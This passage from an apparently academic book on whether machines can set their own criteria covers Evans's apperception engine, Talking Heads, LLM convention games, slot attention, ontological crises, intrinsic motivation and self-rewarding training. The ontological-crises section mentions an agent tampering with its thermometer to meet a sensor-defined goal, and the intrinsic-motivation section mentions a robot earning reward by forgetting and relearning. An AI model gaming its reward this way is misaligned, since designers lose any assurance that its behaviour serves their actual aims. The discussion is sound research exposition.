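In one experiment, Evans gave the engine 50 noisy readings from two light sensors, a and b. He first converted each reading into a string of three binary digits. The sequence began:

a 100, b 101, a 001, b 101, b 000, a 100, a 101, b 100

The engine had to work out which readings belonged to the same moment. It could place each reading after the first in the same moment as the one before or in the next moment. That gives 2⁴⁹ possible groupings, or about 563 trillion, although Evans excluded any in which one sensor had two different readings at the same moment.

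The engine also had to sort the eight possible strings under two concepts, p and q, which roughly separate a light's being on from its being off. It used a tiny neural network with ten adjustable weights. It looked for the grouping, the weights and the theory all at once, and found a theory with a third light, c, that no sensor had detected:

| Moment | Reading from a | Reading from b | a | b | c |
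|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101 | p | p | q |
| 2 | 001 | 101 | q | p | p |
| 3 | 100 | 000 | p | q | p |
| 4 | 101 | 100 | p | p | q |

The theory puts the three lights in a ring and has two causal rules:

If X is q now, X will be p next.

If X is q now and Y is in the next place round the ring, Y will be q next.

So q passes from c to a, then to b, and back to c. At moment 1, neither of the lights the engine has readings from is q, yet a is q at moment 2. The third light, c, explains where the q came from.

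One could explain all the readings without the third light, c, by saying that a turns q when a and b are both p, and then passes the q to b. But this explanation gives no reason for treating a differently from b. With c in the ring, the same two rules apply to every light.

The engine also has to give c a particular string at each moment, as if a sensor had detected it. This is because Evans reads Kant as also requiring that every general judgement about a thing be backed up by a particular perception, real or imagined. Any string that falls under the right concept meets this requirement.

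### Too many theories that fit

A much simpler interpretation also meets the unity conditions, though Evans calls it degenerate. If the engine sorts all eight strings under p, both lights are always p and nothing changes, so the theory needs no causal rules and no third light.

The engine avoids the degenerate theory because of how Evans set up its scoring. Shorter theories score better, which on its own would favour the degenerate one, but a penalty for putting many strings under one concept takes priority. The degenerate theory puts all eight strings under p. The theory with three lights puts five under p and four under q, with the string 011 allowed under either.

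Evans concludes from the comparison that an agent can discriminate more finely among its readings only if it has a theory that explains how the things it has discriminated behave. This fits his example well, since separating p from q gave the engine changes to explain. But whether the engine's world contains three lights passing something round a ring or two lights that never change also depends on a scoring penalty that Evans chose.

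In another experiment, Evans gave the engine a simplified version of Kant's example of looking over a house. The "house" was a 4 × 4 grid of light and dark squares, and the engine received readings from a 2 × 2 window that moved around it. Evans gave the engine the layout of the grid and told it which way the window moved at each step. The engine found a theory in which the pattern stayed the same and only the window moved, so it interpreted successive readings as views of one unchanging thing.

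The engine's picture came out upside down, with "up" interpreted as down, which made no difference to the readings. Evans could see the flip because he had the original picture, but the engine could not have detected it from the readings. The flip is hardly a serious mistake, since it preserves every relation the engine could test. Positing a third light that did not exist would be a real mistake about what there is, but the engine couldn't discover that either, because it has no way to check anything beyond the readings.

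### How well it did

Evans tested the engine on five kinds of sequence. The first came from elementary cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. A rule gives the next state for each of the 2³ = 8 combinations of these three states, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The engine had to work out the rule from a short run of the automaton.

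It also had to continue drum rhythms and nursery tunes such as "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", and to solve puzzles like those in IQ tests. One puzzle Evans described in the newsletter begins a, k, b, k, k, c, k, k, k. The next letter is d, because the sequence goes through the alphabet and each letter is followed by one more k than the last.

The last two kinds of task concern objects more directly. In the binding tasks, the engine had to combine readings from light sensors and touch sensors into one set of objects. The factory's sorting machine had this problem when its camera showed two outlines and its coil gave one pulse. In the occlusion tasks, the engine had to keep track of objects that passed out of sight behind others.

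Evans and colleagues published these results in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2021:

| Kind of sequence | Number tested | Number solved |
|---|---|---|
| Cellular automata | 256 | 249 |
| Rhythms and tunes | 30 | 22 |
| Puzzles from IQ tests | 30 | 23 |
| Binding | 20 | 17 |
| Occlusion | 20 | 18 |

Evans reports that the engine did significantly better than the neural networks he compared it with, and about as well as people on the puzzles, though he hadn't designed it to solve them. It could also work out earlier readings and fill in missing ones, because its theory of what was happening covered the past as well as the future.

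The comparison with neural networks favours the engine, because the sequences were very short and networks usually need a lot of data. It doesn't show how a network would do after training on millions of sequences. Evans attributes the engine's ability to learn from so little to the unity conditions, which exclude many theories before the engine has to compare them. He also concluded from further tests that the engine's special features were essential to its performance. But a condition that helps a program find good theories may not be one that every mind needs in order to have objects.

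The engine also works only on small problems, and Evans lists scaling among its limitations. The kind of solver he used writes out the possible cases of a rule before it searches. The rule that passes q round the ring involves two lights and two places. With three lights and four places, counting the whole of space as a place, it has 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 144 cases. With 100 lights and 100 places, it would have 100 million. For comparison, Evans notes that each human eye has six or seven million cone cells.

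Evans later extended the engine to take in raw images. It worked out sequences from pictures of handwritten digits, using a neural network already trained to recognise them. It also found rules for the puzzle game Sokoban from its pixels, while learning to tell the game's pieces apart. A person had to prepare less in advance, but the engine still used the same kinds of theory and the same unity conditions.

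### What was left to the program

In the flashing-lights experiment, the engine and Evans each settled part of almost everything:

| | What the engine settled | What Evans settled |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Which readings belong to the same moment | That neighbouring readings belong to the same moment or to successive ones |
| Objects | Where the third light is and how it behaves | That there are three lights |
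| Concepts | Which strings fall under p and which under q | That there are two such concepts, and that each light has exactly one |
| Laws | The two causal rules | The logical language for writing rules, and the program that carries them out |
| Choice of theory | Nothing | The unity conditions and the scoring |

Most surprisingly, Evans's specification for this run already listed three objects, although there were only two sensors and the engine is supposed to have invented the third, c. The engine made c an unseen light whose changes explain the other two. In general, it can try larger and larger vocabularies, so the number of objects need not always come from Evans.

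Even so, the engine settled far more than the sorting machine did. Pask's cell developed a new way to detect sound, and Thompson's chip developed a new way to tell two tones apart, but neither produced anything like an unseen object that obeys the same laws as the visible ones. People can also inspect the engine's criterion for objects, because it writes its theories in a readable form. An engineer can look up the rules that mention c to see why the engine treats c as one thing.

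### Conditions for any mind

Evans has a good reply to the complaint that he supplied the unity conditions himself. If Kant was right, any physical system must meet such conditions to represent a world, so Evans didn't choose the conditions he wrote down. Similarly, a teacher who tells a child that a light can't be both on and off at once isn't imposing a personal preference.

Evans adds that Kant's conditions leave the agent a great deal of freedom. Just as Kant's moral agent may adopt any principle that everyone could act on, Evans's thinker may construct any theory that holds together as an account of one world. Evans writes, "I am continually constructing the program that I then execute." He also says that the conditions for experiencing a single world are the same as the conditions for there being a self who experiences it. In *Hyeongjoo Kim and Dieter Schönecker (eds), Kant and Artificial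 Intelligence*, a review of the collection containing Evans's 2022 chapter, Compston (2024) takes Evans to claim that such an AI could be, in some essential respects, a person like us. That claim goes well beyond interpreting two flashing lights, though what Evans says about the self could lead a reader to it.

The reply works only for conditions that every mind needs, and Evans's own program gives reason to doubt that one of them is necessary. On his reading of Kant, an agent may treat two events as simultaneous only if it judges that each affects the other. The engine treats readings as simultaneous without making that judgment, so either it doesn't represent a world or this condition isn't necessary for representing one.

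The scoring is harder to defend in this way. Evans acknowledges that Kant gives no guidance on how to choose among the theories that meet the conditions, so he had to go beyond Kant. He justifies his choice with an argument from probability, and any learner needs some such preference, since its readings always fit more than one theory. People seem to start with such preferences too, but a physicist can come to think that her taste for simple theories has misled her about a particular problem, while the engine can't detect a fault in its scoring, however badly its theories turn out.

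### Who does the counting

Even if the conditions are right, Evans's question about the barometer also applies to the engine. When the engine puts the string 100 under p, does it count the string as representing a light, or do we just interpret what it does that way? Searle could carry out the engine's search by hand and produce a page of ps and qs without knowing that they had anything to do with lights.

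Evans would answer that applying the right kind of rules is counting, and that the engine needs to perform no further act, just as pushing a piece of wood in the right circumstances is moving a knight. But pushing the wood is moving a knight only because people play chess. Evans has to show that rules can do for a machine, without anyone else's help, what players do for the piece of wood.

His description of an agent with original intentionality suggests what this would take. Such an agent interprets its readings as the effects of outside objects on its own body. The flashing-lights theory doesn't do this, because it treats the sensor itself as p or q and includes no outside object that causes the reading. The theory of the house comes closer. One of its rules is that a sensor reads 1 if it is over a lit square. The theory therefore distinguishes the reading from the square that causes it,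 and the square can stay lit after the sensor has moved away. Smith thought a machine would have to keep track of things it was not in contact with, and the engine does so here on a very small scale. But Evans, not the engine, moved the window, so the engine could not use the sensors as a body to find things out.

### When the theory is wrong

Haugeland's chess player could tell that something was wrong because she could see a bishop where no bishop could be. The engine can do something a little like this. Its network allows the string 011 to fall under both p and q, but no light can be both, so the engine must pick one. Like the chess player who wonders whether a shadow misled her, it can change how it classifies what it sensed to keep its theory consistent. But it can't take another reading or conclude that its whole way of dividing things into p and q has failed.

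A false theory has no consequences for the engine, which doesn't deteriorate as an organism would and doesn't use the theory to do anything. Evans can reply that this misses the point, because Kant was asking what it takes to represent a world at all, truly or falsely, and not why anyone should mind being wrong. That reply is fair but incomplete. If the engine is to set its own criterion of correctness, the difference between a true theory and a false one must be a difference for the engine. At present it can only distinguish theories that fit the readings it already has from theories that don't.

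Suppose that after the 50 readings the lights begin to follow a different pattern. The engine takes a whole sequence at once and does not revise its theories as new readings come in, so someone would have to give it the old and new readings together and start the search again. It might return a theory with a fourth light, and this theory might be better. But the engine would not treat the ring of three lights as a mistake, because the new search would start without the old theory.

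This is a serious shortcoming by Evans's own standard. Wittgenstein pointed out that no set of rules covers every case. His example is a chair that keeps vanishing and reappearing. Nobody has rules ready for this, but people could make some up if they had to. Evans replies in his American Philosophical Association article that a thinker must keep making new rules. He says that an agent that stopped doing so would be "merely a machine". In the thesis, he accepts that this shortcoming makes the engine only a partial implementation of Kant's vision.

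In 2022 he argued that original intentionality also requires a machine to defer to the world. For this he turned from Kant to Robert Brandom's interpretation of Hegel, and to a process Brandom calls recollection. In recollection, someone who has changed her mind retells her earlier views as a series of attempts, some better than others, to get the same thing right. Astronomers can say, for example, that Le Verrier was trying to explain Mercury's orbit, and that he was right about the extra rotation but wrong about the planet. To do the same with its lights, the engine would have to keep its discarded theories and work out which parts of them had been about something real.

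## Machines that form their own categories, from 1999

Evans's engine worked alone, so only its own readings could provide evidence against the way it sorted them. The Belgian AI researcher Luc Steels launched the Talking Heads experiment in 1999. Its machines formed categories of what they saw and then had to make other machines understand those categories.

*Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning*, by Steels, Kaplan and colleagues, describes pairs of steerable cameras in Paris, Brussels, Tokyo and other cities. Each pair faced a white board with coloured shapes stuck to it. Programs called agents travelled between the cities over the internet, and each took control of a camera to play a game. According to *The Guessing Game*, a short account from Steels's laboratory, the VUB Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in Brussels, the agents began with no words or categories from people.

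### One round of the guessing game

An agent's software cuts the camera image into separate shapes and measures each one on several scales, such as horizontal position, height on the board and redness. Suppose that every scale runs from 0 to 1. A circle is at 0.2 on the horizontal scale and 0.3 on the vertical one, and a square is at 0.7 and 0.8. A round might go like this:

1. One agent, the speaker, picks the circle as its topic. It needs a category that covers the circle but not the square. It has none, so it splits the horizontal scale in half. The lower half, 0 to 0.5, means roughly "left".
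2. It has no word for this category, so it makes up a random one, "rovati", and sends it to the other agent, the hearer.
3. The hearer doesn't know the word, and the round fails. The speaker now points to the circle by turning its camera towards it and zooming in.
4. The hearer looks for a category of its own that picks out the circle. It might choose 0 to 0.5 on the vertical scale, roughly "low", and store that as the meaning of "rovati".

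The agents now mean different things by "rovati", but they will understand each other as long as the shape on the left is also the lower one. If a later board has a square at the top left and a circle at the bottom right, the speaker, who means "left", will use "rovati" for the square, and the hearer, who means "lower", will point to the circle. Both agents then lower the score they keep for the meaning they used. After a successful round, they raise that score and lower the scores of competing meanings. In the real experiment, "bozopite" meant both "large in area" and "wide" until the agents had seen enough shapes that were one but not the other to settle on one meaning.

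Over four months in 1999, nearly 2,000 agents played 400,000 rounds. They created 8,000 words and 500 concepts, but came to rely on about 100 words, for concepts such as up, left, green and large. In a second run in 2000, new agents at first joined too quickly for a shared language to form.

The agents decided where to divide scales that the engineers had chosen. One scale ran from red to green and another from yellow to blue, so the success of words for red and green is not very surprising. Members of the public could also teach the agents words through a website. Because the engineers wrote the software that cut the image into shapes, no agent had to decide whether two overlapping shapes were one thing or two.

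A round succeeded if the hearer pointed to the shape the speaker had picked, even if the two agents meant different things by the word. Nobody checked their categories. Unlike Wittgenstein's diarist, each agent could find out from the result that it had used a word differently from someone else. Steels and colleagues tested how much the agents depended on pointing. When pointing in a simulation was very unreliable, no shared vocabulary formed. They then made it more reliable until the agents had a vocabulary, and when they made it unreliable again, the agents still understood one another. But the engineers had written the rule that counted a correct guess as a success, much as Pask had decided when his cell would get more current.

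### Names that nobody chose

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a simpler game with language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, published in *Science Advances* in 2025. A typical group had 24 agents, all running the same model. The experimenters repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each agent picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see its last five games, but its instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a group.

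With three of the four models, groups settled on a single letter by about the 15th round. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that could choose from all 26 letters.

Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. In a version with only Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, too close to half to count as a bias. By their third game, agents chose M 56.3% of the time. The bias came from how the model responded to its history. If an agent had played M against Q and then Q against M, it chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Agents that had played a few games therefore favoured M, which made M a better choice for their partners too.

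Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that a group can reverse its members' individual preference. Given the words "straight" and "gay", a single Llama agent favoured "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Given "her" and "his", individual agents from four models had almost the same tendencies, yet groups running two of the models settled on "her" and groups running the other two settled on "his". Larger groups were more predictable, and above a certain size (from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words) every group that agreed chose the same word.

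Flint Ashery and her co-authors also tried to overturn agreements by adding committed agents, which always gave the other letter. With Llama 3, 2% was enough in one case, or one agent in a group of 48. With Llama 2, it took as many as 67%. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) suspected that the models were repeating what they had read about such games. They described the game to each of 14 models ten times, and most models recognised it as a coordination game and recommended sticking with a choice that had worked. Barrie and Törnberg add that the same suspicion applies to people, since economics students reach the textbook outcome in these games more often than others do.

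Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that, from each model's perspective, it had only one partner. If every agent had stuck with the first letter that worked, different pairs would have stuck with different letters, and the group would never have agreed. Knowledge of coordination games would also give a model no reason to prefer M to Q. This argument is convincing about how the group chose its letter, but the agents did not have to discover that matching was a success, because that was in their instructions.

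### Wrong or merely unusual

Suppose a group has settled on M and one agent keeps answering Q. Both it and its partner lose 50 points each time, so the penalty doesn't show which of them was at fault. The partner can't object, because it can only choose a letter. When enough committed agents answered Q, the others began to answer Q too.

The philosopher David Lewis held in 1969 that people follow a convention because each expects the others to follow it and benefits from doing the same. Guala (2013), in *The normativity of Lewis conventions*, observes that conventions of this kind are "intrinsically non-normative", and argues that real ones also have a normative element. For example, a colleague who eats lunch at three is only unusual, but if he pushes into the lunch queue he has done something wrong, and someone will probably tell him so.

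*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) explains the difference by how others react to a behaviour. A behaviour is a norm if a community has a settled practice of encouraging it or discouraging the alternatives, so a convention need not be a norm. By this test, the language models had only a convention about letters, so the agent that answered Q was merely unusual.

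A later experiment supports this reading. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, put 16 agents in networks where each played only with its three neighbours. They then looked for a simple rule that would predict the agents' choices. One candidate was to choose whatever partners had chosen most often. If b is the fraction of recent games in which the partner chose a certain letter, the expected score for choosing it is

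100b − 50(1 − b)

For a letter that partners chose in three of the last five games, this is 60 − 20 = 40 points. The rule fitted the agents' choices well, which suggests that they were predicting their partners and not just repeating what had earned them points. But an agent can follow the rule without any view of what its partners *ought* to choose. The groups also often failed to agree, especially in networks with tight clusters, where several letters stayed in use, so an agent that was unusual in one cluster could have been ordinary in the next.

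*Behavior is Not Enough* (September 2026) argues that most research on societies of language models has ignored the difference between shared behaviour and norms. It proposes measuring separately what agents expect others to do and what they expect others to approve of. Asking the models may not settle much, since they can repeat what people have written about norms. An agent giving up some of its own points to penalise a partner for answering Q would be better evidence. Such penalties would bring the group closer to the communities that Kripke and Brandom had in mind, whose members correct one another.

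Even then, the whole group could not be wrong about M, because the letter doesn't stand for anything. The Talking Heads' words did stand for things, so an agent that misjudged a shape's position could use the group's word for "left" and still be wrong about where the shape was.

### Slots that compete for an image

Neither experiment let the machines decide what counted as one thing. Researchers in *object-centric learning* try to build networks that divide an image into objects without anyone labelling the objects for them. Much of this work uses a method from 2020 that Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced. It works roughly as follows:

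1. A network describes each small patch of the image with a list of numbers.
2. The program creates a fixed number of slots, K. Each slot is also a list of numbers and should end up describing one object.
3. The program measures how well each patch matches each slot, and shares the patch out among the slots. If the match with slot k is s<sub>k</sub>, that slot's share is e<sup>s<sub>k</sub></sup> / (e<sup>s<sub>1</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>s<sub>K</sub></sup>).
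4. The program updates each slot using an average of the patches, weighted by the slot's shares. It then repeats steps 3 and 4 a few times.
5. Another network tries to rebuild the image from the slots alone, and training adjusts the whole system to reduce the error.

The shares of a patch add up to 1, so one slot's share can grow only if others shrink. With two slots, a patch with a match score of 2 for the first and 0 for the second goes 88% to the first and 12% to the second. After the update, the first slot usually resembles the patch more and gets a larger share of it in the next round. *Improving Object-centric Learning with Query Optimization* (2022) describes this as slots competing to explain parts of the image.

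Nobody tells the network where one object ends and another begins, but its designers influence where it draws the boundaries, for example by choosing the number of slots. Given a picture of two bolts on a conveyor belt, a network with three slots could assign one to each bolt and one to the belt. With two slots, at least two of these would have to share a slot, and with six, the head of a bolt may get a different slot from its shank. *QASA* (2026) lets the number of slots vary, guided by a measure of quality, but researchers chose that measure too.

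Designers also choose what the network must rebuild or predict. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) lists several successors to the original method. One predicts how each part of a video moves, another predicts depth, and a third rebuilds the features that an already trained network computes from the image. The choice can affect which objects the network separates. Bolts on a moving belt travel at the same speed as the belt, so training the network to predict motion doesn't help it separate them from the belt. Training it to predict depth does, because the bolts stick up.

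By 2026 slot attention had become a mainstream method, according to *QASA*, and researchers were trying to make it work on photographs and videos of ordinary scenes. In *ContextFusion and Bootstrap*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) say that existing versions are too sensitive to low-level features and not sensitive enough to shapes and contours. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Shepherding Slots to Objects*, had already added parts to the method to stop slots from following "background noise". These changes are improvements if the aim is to find the things people would point to, but a maintenance engineer looking at a conveyor belt might care more about a patch of rust than about the bolts.

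Researchers usually score a network by comparing how it divides an image with masks that show the area each object covers. People draw the masks for photographs, and graphics software supplies them for computer-generated scenes. If the masks show a bolt and the washer on it as two objects, a network that groups them as one scores lower, even though a customer who ordered bolts with washers fitted would also count them as one. The masks are not normally used in training, but researchers keep the network designs that score well, so human outlines still influence which designs are used.

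The network can't detect when it has divided an image into objects that don't fit the world, so it falls well short of what Smith called registration. Its training error measures only how well it can rebuild its target from the slots, and a single slot may be enough to rebuild both a bolt and its washer. Using slots to plan actions could help, because a robot that treated the bolt and washer as one object might fail to pick up the washer, but a designer would still have to decide whether that counted as a failure.

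### Chess concepts that nobody taught

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its programmers gave it the rules and scored only wins, draws and losses, so nobody told it which features of a position mattered. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the trained network for concepts that human players might not know. They chose positions that illustrated each concept and used them to teach four top grandmasters. All four got better at solving such positions.

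Four players is a small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. Still, the result is hard to explain if AlphaZero had only rediscovered what grandmasters already knew. It also reverses the relation between the grocer and his till, because the players changed their answers to match the machine's.

They had good reason to, since AlphaZero's concepts had helped it win games. A concept that looks promising can turn out to lose, however many players or programs agree on it, so AlphaZero could be wrong in a way that the agents with their letters could not. AlphaZero found new kinds of position, but people had already decided what counted as winning and what the pieces were. Because the program considers only legal moves, it would never have to deal with a bishop on the wrong colour.

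### When the objects change

A machine that could change which objects it recognizes would face a problem that AlphaZero doesn't have. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics and adopts a model of the world in which atoms are not clearly defined or don't appear at all. Because its goal is defined in terms of atoms, it no longer determines what the agent should do. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is an agent's model of what exists.

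One possible solution is to define the goal in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers want the agent to change the world, and an agent whose goal is only a reading may tamper with the sensor. An agent that had to keep a thermometer at 20°C could do so by wrapping it in a warm cloth.

He proposes translating the goal instead, and tries this on a small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and stepping into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so that place has a value of 1 and the others have 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

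The method looks for two tables of probabilities. One, φ, translates each new place into old ones, and the other, φ⁻¹, translates back. Good tables should let either model replace the other. For example, suppose the agent is at new place 2 and steps right. The new model predicts that it will be at new place 3. De Blanc's method gets the old model's prediction by translating new place 2 into old place 2, taking a step right to old place 3, and translating the result back. In his best solution, this gives new place 4 with a probability of 71.5% and new place 3 with only 28.3%.

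De Blanc measures such mismatches with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. When the true outcome is certain and the approximation gives it probability q, the divergence is −ln q, here −ln 0.283, or about 1.26. He adds up the divergences for every place and action in both directions, along with those for what the agent would see. A program starts with random tables and keeps making small changes that reduce the total. It can get stuck in a poor solution, so de Blanc ran it ten times and kept the best result.

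The value of a new place is then the average value of the old places it translates into. The last column below applies the same table to a different goal, standing at the third of the four old places:

| New place | Translates into | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old place 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Old place 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Old place 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 | 0.496 |
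| 4 | Old place 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Old place 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, which de Blanc thinks is the most natural answer. With the other goal, it goes to place 4. This is correct if its designer wanted it next to the right end, but wrong if she wanted it two steps from the left end. Both descriptions fitted the same place in the old corridor, and neither the agent's model nor its list of values records which one she meant.

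De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. He leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors change, or if its models are continuous rather than made up of separate places. It is also unclear who could check a translation. The agent can't check it against its old goal, which doesn't cover the new places, and it has no new goal until it accepts a translation. De Blanc checked the result against his own intuitions.

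He notes that people have ontological crises too. Suppose a cat owner tells her gardener never to plant lilies, and the gardener later learns that botanists no longer classify daylilies as lilies. He couldn't tell from a table matching the old classification to the new one whether daylilies were now allowed. He would need to know that she banned lilies because they poison cats, and that daylilies do too.

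## Machines that set and grade their own tasks, from 2004

De Blanc's agent had no way to tell whether it had translated its goal correctly. The two questions that Rafiee and Sutton ask, whether a system evaluates its own behaviour and whether the criteria come from the system, help to explain what such an agent lacks. The two researchers give these answers for five kinds of system:

| Kind of system | Does it evaluate its own behaviour? | Where do the criteria come from? |
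|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | No | Labels that people provide |
| Planning | Only by checking whether it has met stated conditions, usually yes or no | Goals that someone gave it in advance |
| Control | Yes, continuously, by its distance from a target | A target or cost function that someone chose |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, over whole courses of action | A reward function that someone wrote |
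| Intrinsic motivation | Yes, for example by how fast its predictions improve | Less rigidly fixed in advance, but not from the system's own organisation |

A planning program that has to get a parcel to room 5 treats leaving it outside the door as no better than never picking it up. Control and reinforcement learning can grade degrees of success, but someone else still decides that the parcel belongs in room 5. Only intrinsic motivation begins to change who chooses the goal.

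### Rewarding a learner for its own progress

In 2004 Satinder Singh, Andrew Barto and Nuttapong Chentanez described a program that learned in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell and a toy monkey. It got a reward when a light or sound changed in a way it had not predicted. As its predictions improved, the reward shrank and the program moved on to something else. The skills it picked up later helped it with the long series of steps needed to make the monkey cry out. Its designers had not told it to practise with the light switch, but they had chosen changes in light and sound as the events that could earn this reward.

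Rewarding surprise has a drawback, because some things stay surprising forever. Many researchers therefore reward *learning progress* instead:

learning progress = earlier prediction error − recent prediction error

Suppose a robot can do three things, and compares its average error over its last 20 attempts at each with its average over the 20 before that:

| Activity | Earlier error | Recent error | Learning progress |
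|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a lamp that never changes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Watching static on a screen | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Rolling a bolt across the floor | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

A robot rewarded for accurate predictions would watch a steady lamp, which is easy to predict, and one rewarded for surprise would watch static, which stays unpredictable. A robot rewarded for learning progress would roll a bolt, because its predictions of the bolt's motion improve with practice. Once its prediction error stops falling, at say 0.05, it would no longer be rewarded for rolling the bolt and would switch to another activity.

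In 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner tried letting a robot dog set and grade its own tasks on a baby's play mat. The dog could turn its head, bash things and bite. It began by moving more or less at random and, without a preset order of lessons, progressed to mostly biting the toy it could bite and bashing the one it could bash.

The designers wrote the formula, though, and small changes to it matter. Suppose the robot forgets how bolts roll, so its error rises from 0.05 to 0.25, and then learns it again. Its progress is −0.20 and then +0.20, which adds up to zero. If the designers had counted only the gains, the robot could have earned a reward every time it forgot and relearned the same thing.

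The robot also has no criterion for judging that something isn't worth learning. If it could slowly memorise the scratches on thousands of bolts, it would keep being rewarded for its progress, whereas a person doing the same might ask what the point was.

### Goals that nobody assigned

Other programs make up their own goals. In a method that Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, a robot arm tries to push a puck to a target. When it misses, it also learns from the attempt as if the target had been wherever the puck went. This helps the arm learn how to reach that second place. Although the program sets this goal after the attempt, the arm can still fail to meet it the next time someone asks it to put the puck there.

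Cédric Colas, Oudeyer and colleagues call agents that generate and pursue their own goals *autotelic*. In their 2022 survey, a goal consists of a description of what to achieve and a function that scores whether the agent has achieved it, so an agent that invents a goal also needs a way to tell when it has succeeded.

IMAGINE, an earlier program by Colas and colleagues, moved around a simulated room, and a simulated partner described what it had done, such as making an animal grow by bringing it food or water. From these descriptions it learned a function for checking whether a sentence matched what had happened, and so whether it had met a goal. It then recombined words to make new goals that the partner had never mentioned, such as growing a plant.

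Plants in this world grow only with water. At first the program brought them food, as it had with animals. After practising its invented goal, it brought water more often, because its learned function could detect whether a plant had grown. The program therefore improved at a goal nobody had given it, using a judgement it had not been given for that case. This goes further than the robot dog. However, the researchers had written the partner's sentences, the method for recombining them and the rule that counted achieving an invented goal as success.

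### Problems that a computer can check

Language models can invent much harder tasks. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model both set problems about short computer programs and solve them. Suppose the model writes a program that doubles a number and adds 1, and chooses 7 as the input. The computer runs the program and gets 15. This makes three kinds of problem possible:

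- *Deduction*: given the program and the input 7, predict the output.
- *Abduction*: given the program and the output 15, find an input that produces it.
- *Induction*: given several inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program.

The computer checks the answers by running code. In an abduction problem, any input that gives the right output is accepted. If the program squares a number and the output is 9, both 3 and −3 are correct, even if the model used 3 when it set the problem.

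The induction problems raise the same difficulty as plus and quus, because infinitely many programs fit any list of examples. Zhao and colleagues dealt with this by adding the description and hiding half of the examples until the answer was checked. A quus-like program would still pass if it differed from the intended one only on inputs outside the examples.

The model also gets a reward for setting good problems. If r is the fraction of its own attempts that succeed, then

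reward for setting the problem = 1 − r, if r is more than 0 and less than 1

reward for setting the problem = 0, otherwise

If the model solves a problem it set in two attempts out of eight, it gets 0.75 for having set it. It gets 0.25 if it solves the problem six times, and nothing if it always or never succeeds. The highest score therefore goes to problems that the model rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues say the rule favours moderate difficulty.

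A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained in this way raised its average score from 56.6 to 61.6 on three coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on six mathematics tests, although it had practised only on coding problems it had set itself. Its overall average of 50.4 was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems selected by people. The method worked less well with Llama 3.1, adding 3.2 points, while training on selected problems added 4.5.

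"Zero data" refers only to this stage of training. The model had already learned from a huge amount of human writing and code. Zhao and colleagues also wrote both reward rules, banned programs that used certain sensitive packages, and rejected any program that gave different outputs when they ran it twice. They did not write the answers to the problems, and even a confident answer from the model to a problem it had set could turn out to be wrong.

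### Ten answers and a vote

Most questions don't come with a program that can check the answer, so researchers have also tried letting a model grade itself by majority vote. The model answers the same question many times, and every answer that agrees with the most common one gets a reward.

Suppose a shelf holds three packs of four bolts and three loose bolts, and a model has to say how many bolts there are. Of its ten answers, four give the correct total, 15, and six forget the loose bolts and say 12. The vote rewards 12. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give a formula for what happens next. If p is the majority answer's share, then a complete update would change it to

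pk / (pk + 1 − p)

where k is a number greater than 1 that depends on how tightly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. If k = 2, each update doubles the odds of saying 12:

| Updates | Share that says 12 (agreement) | Share that says 15 (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.857 | 0.143 |
| 3 | 0.923 | 0.077 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

A real update raises the majority answer's share only part of the way to 1. But He and colleagues prove that the share still approaches 1, whether the answer is right or wrong, as long as the majority answer stays the same and every update increases its share. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) makes the same point in a short proposition.

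The vote works much better if the wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose four of ten answers are 15, which is correct, and the other six are 9, 12, 14, 16, 20 and 60. The model is still right only 40% of the time, but now 15 wins the vote, and training raises the model's accuracy towards 100%. The method relies on errors being more scattered than correct answers, which is often true of a model that has learned from people's mathematics.

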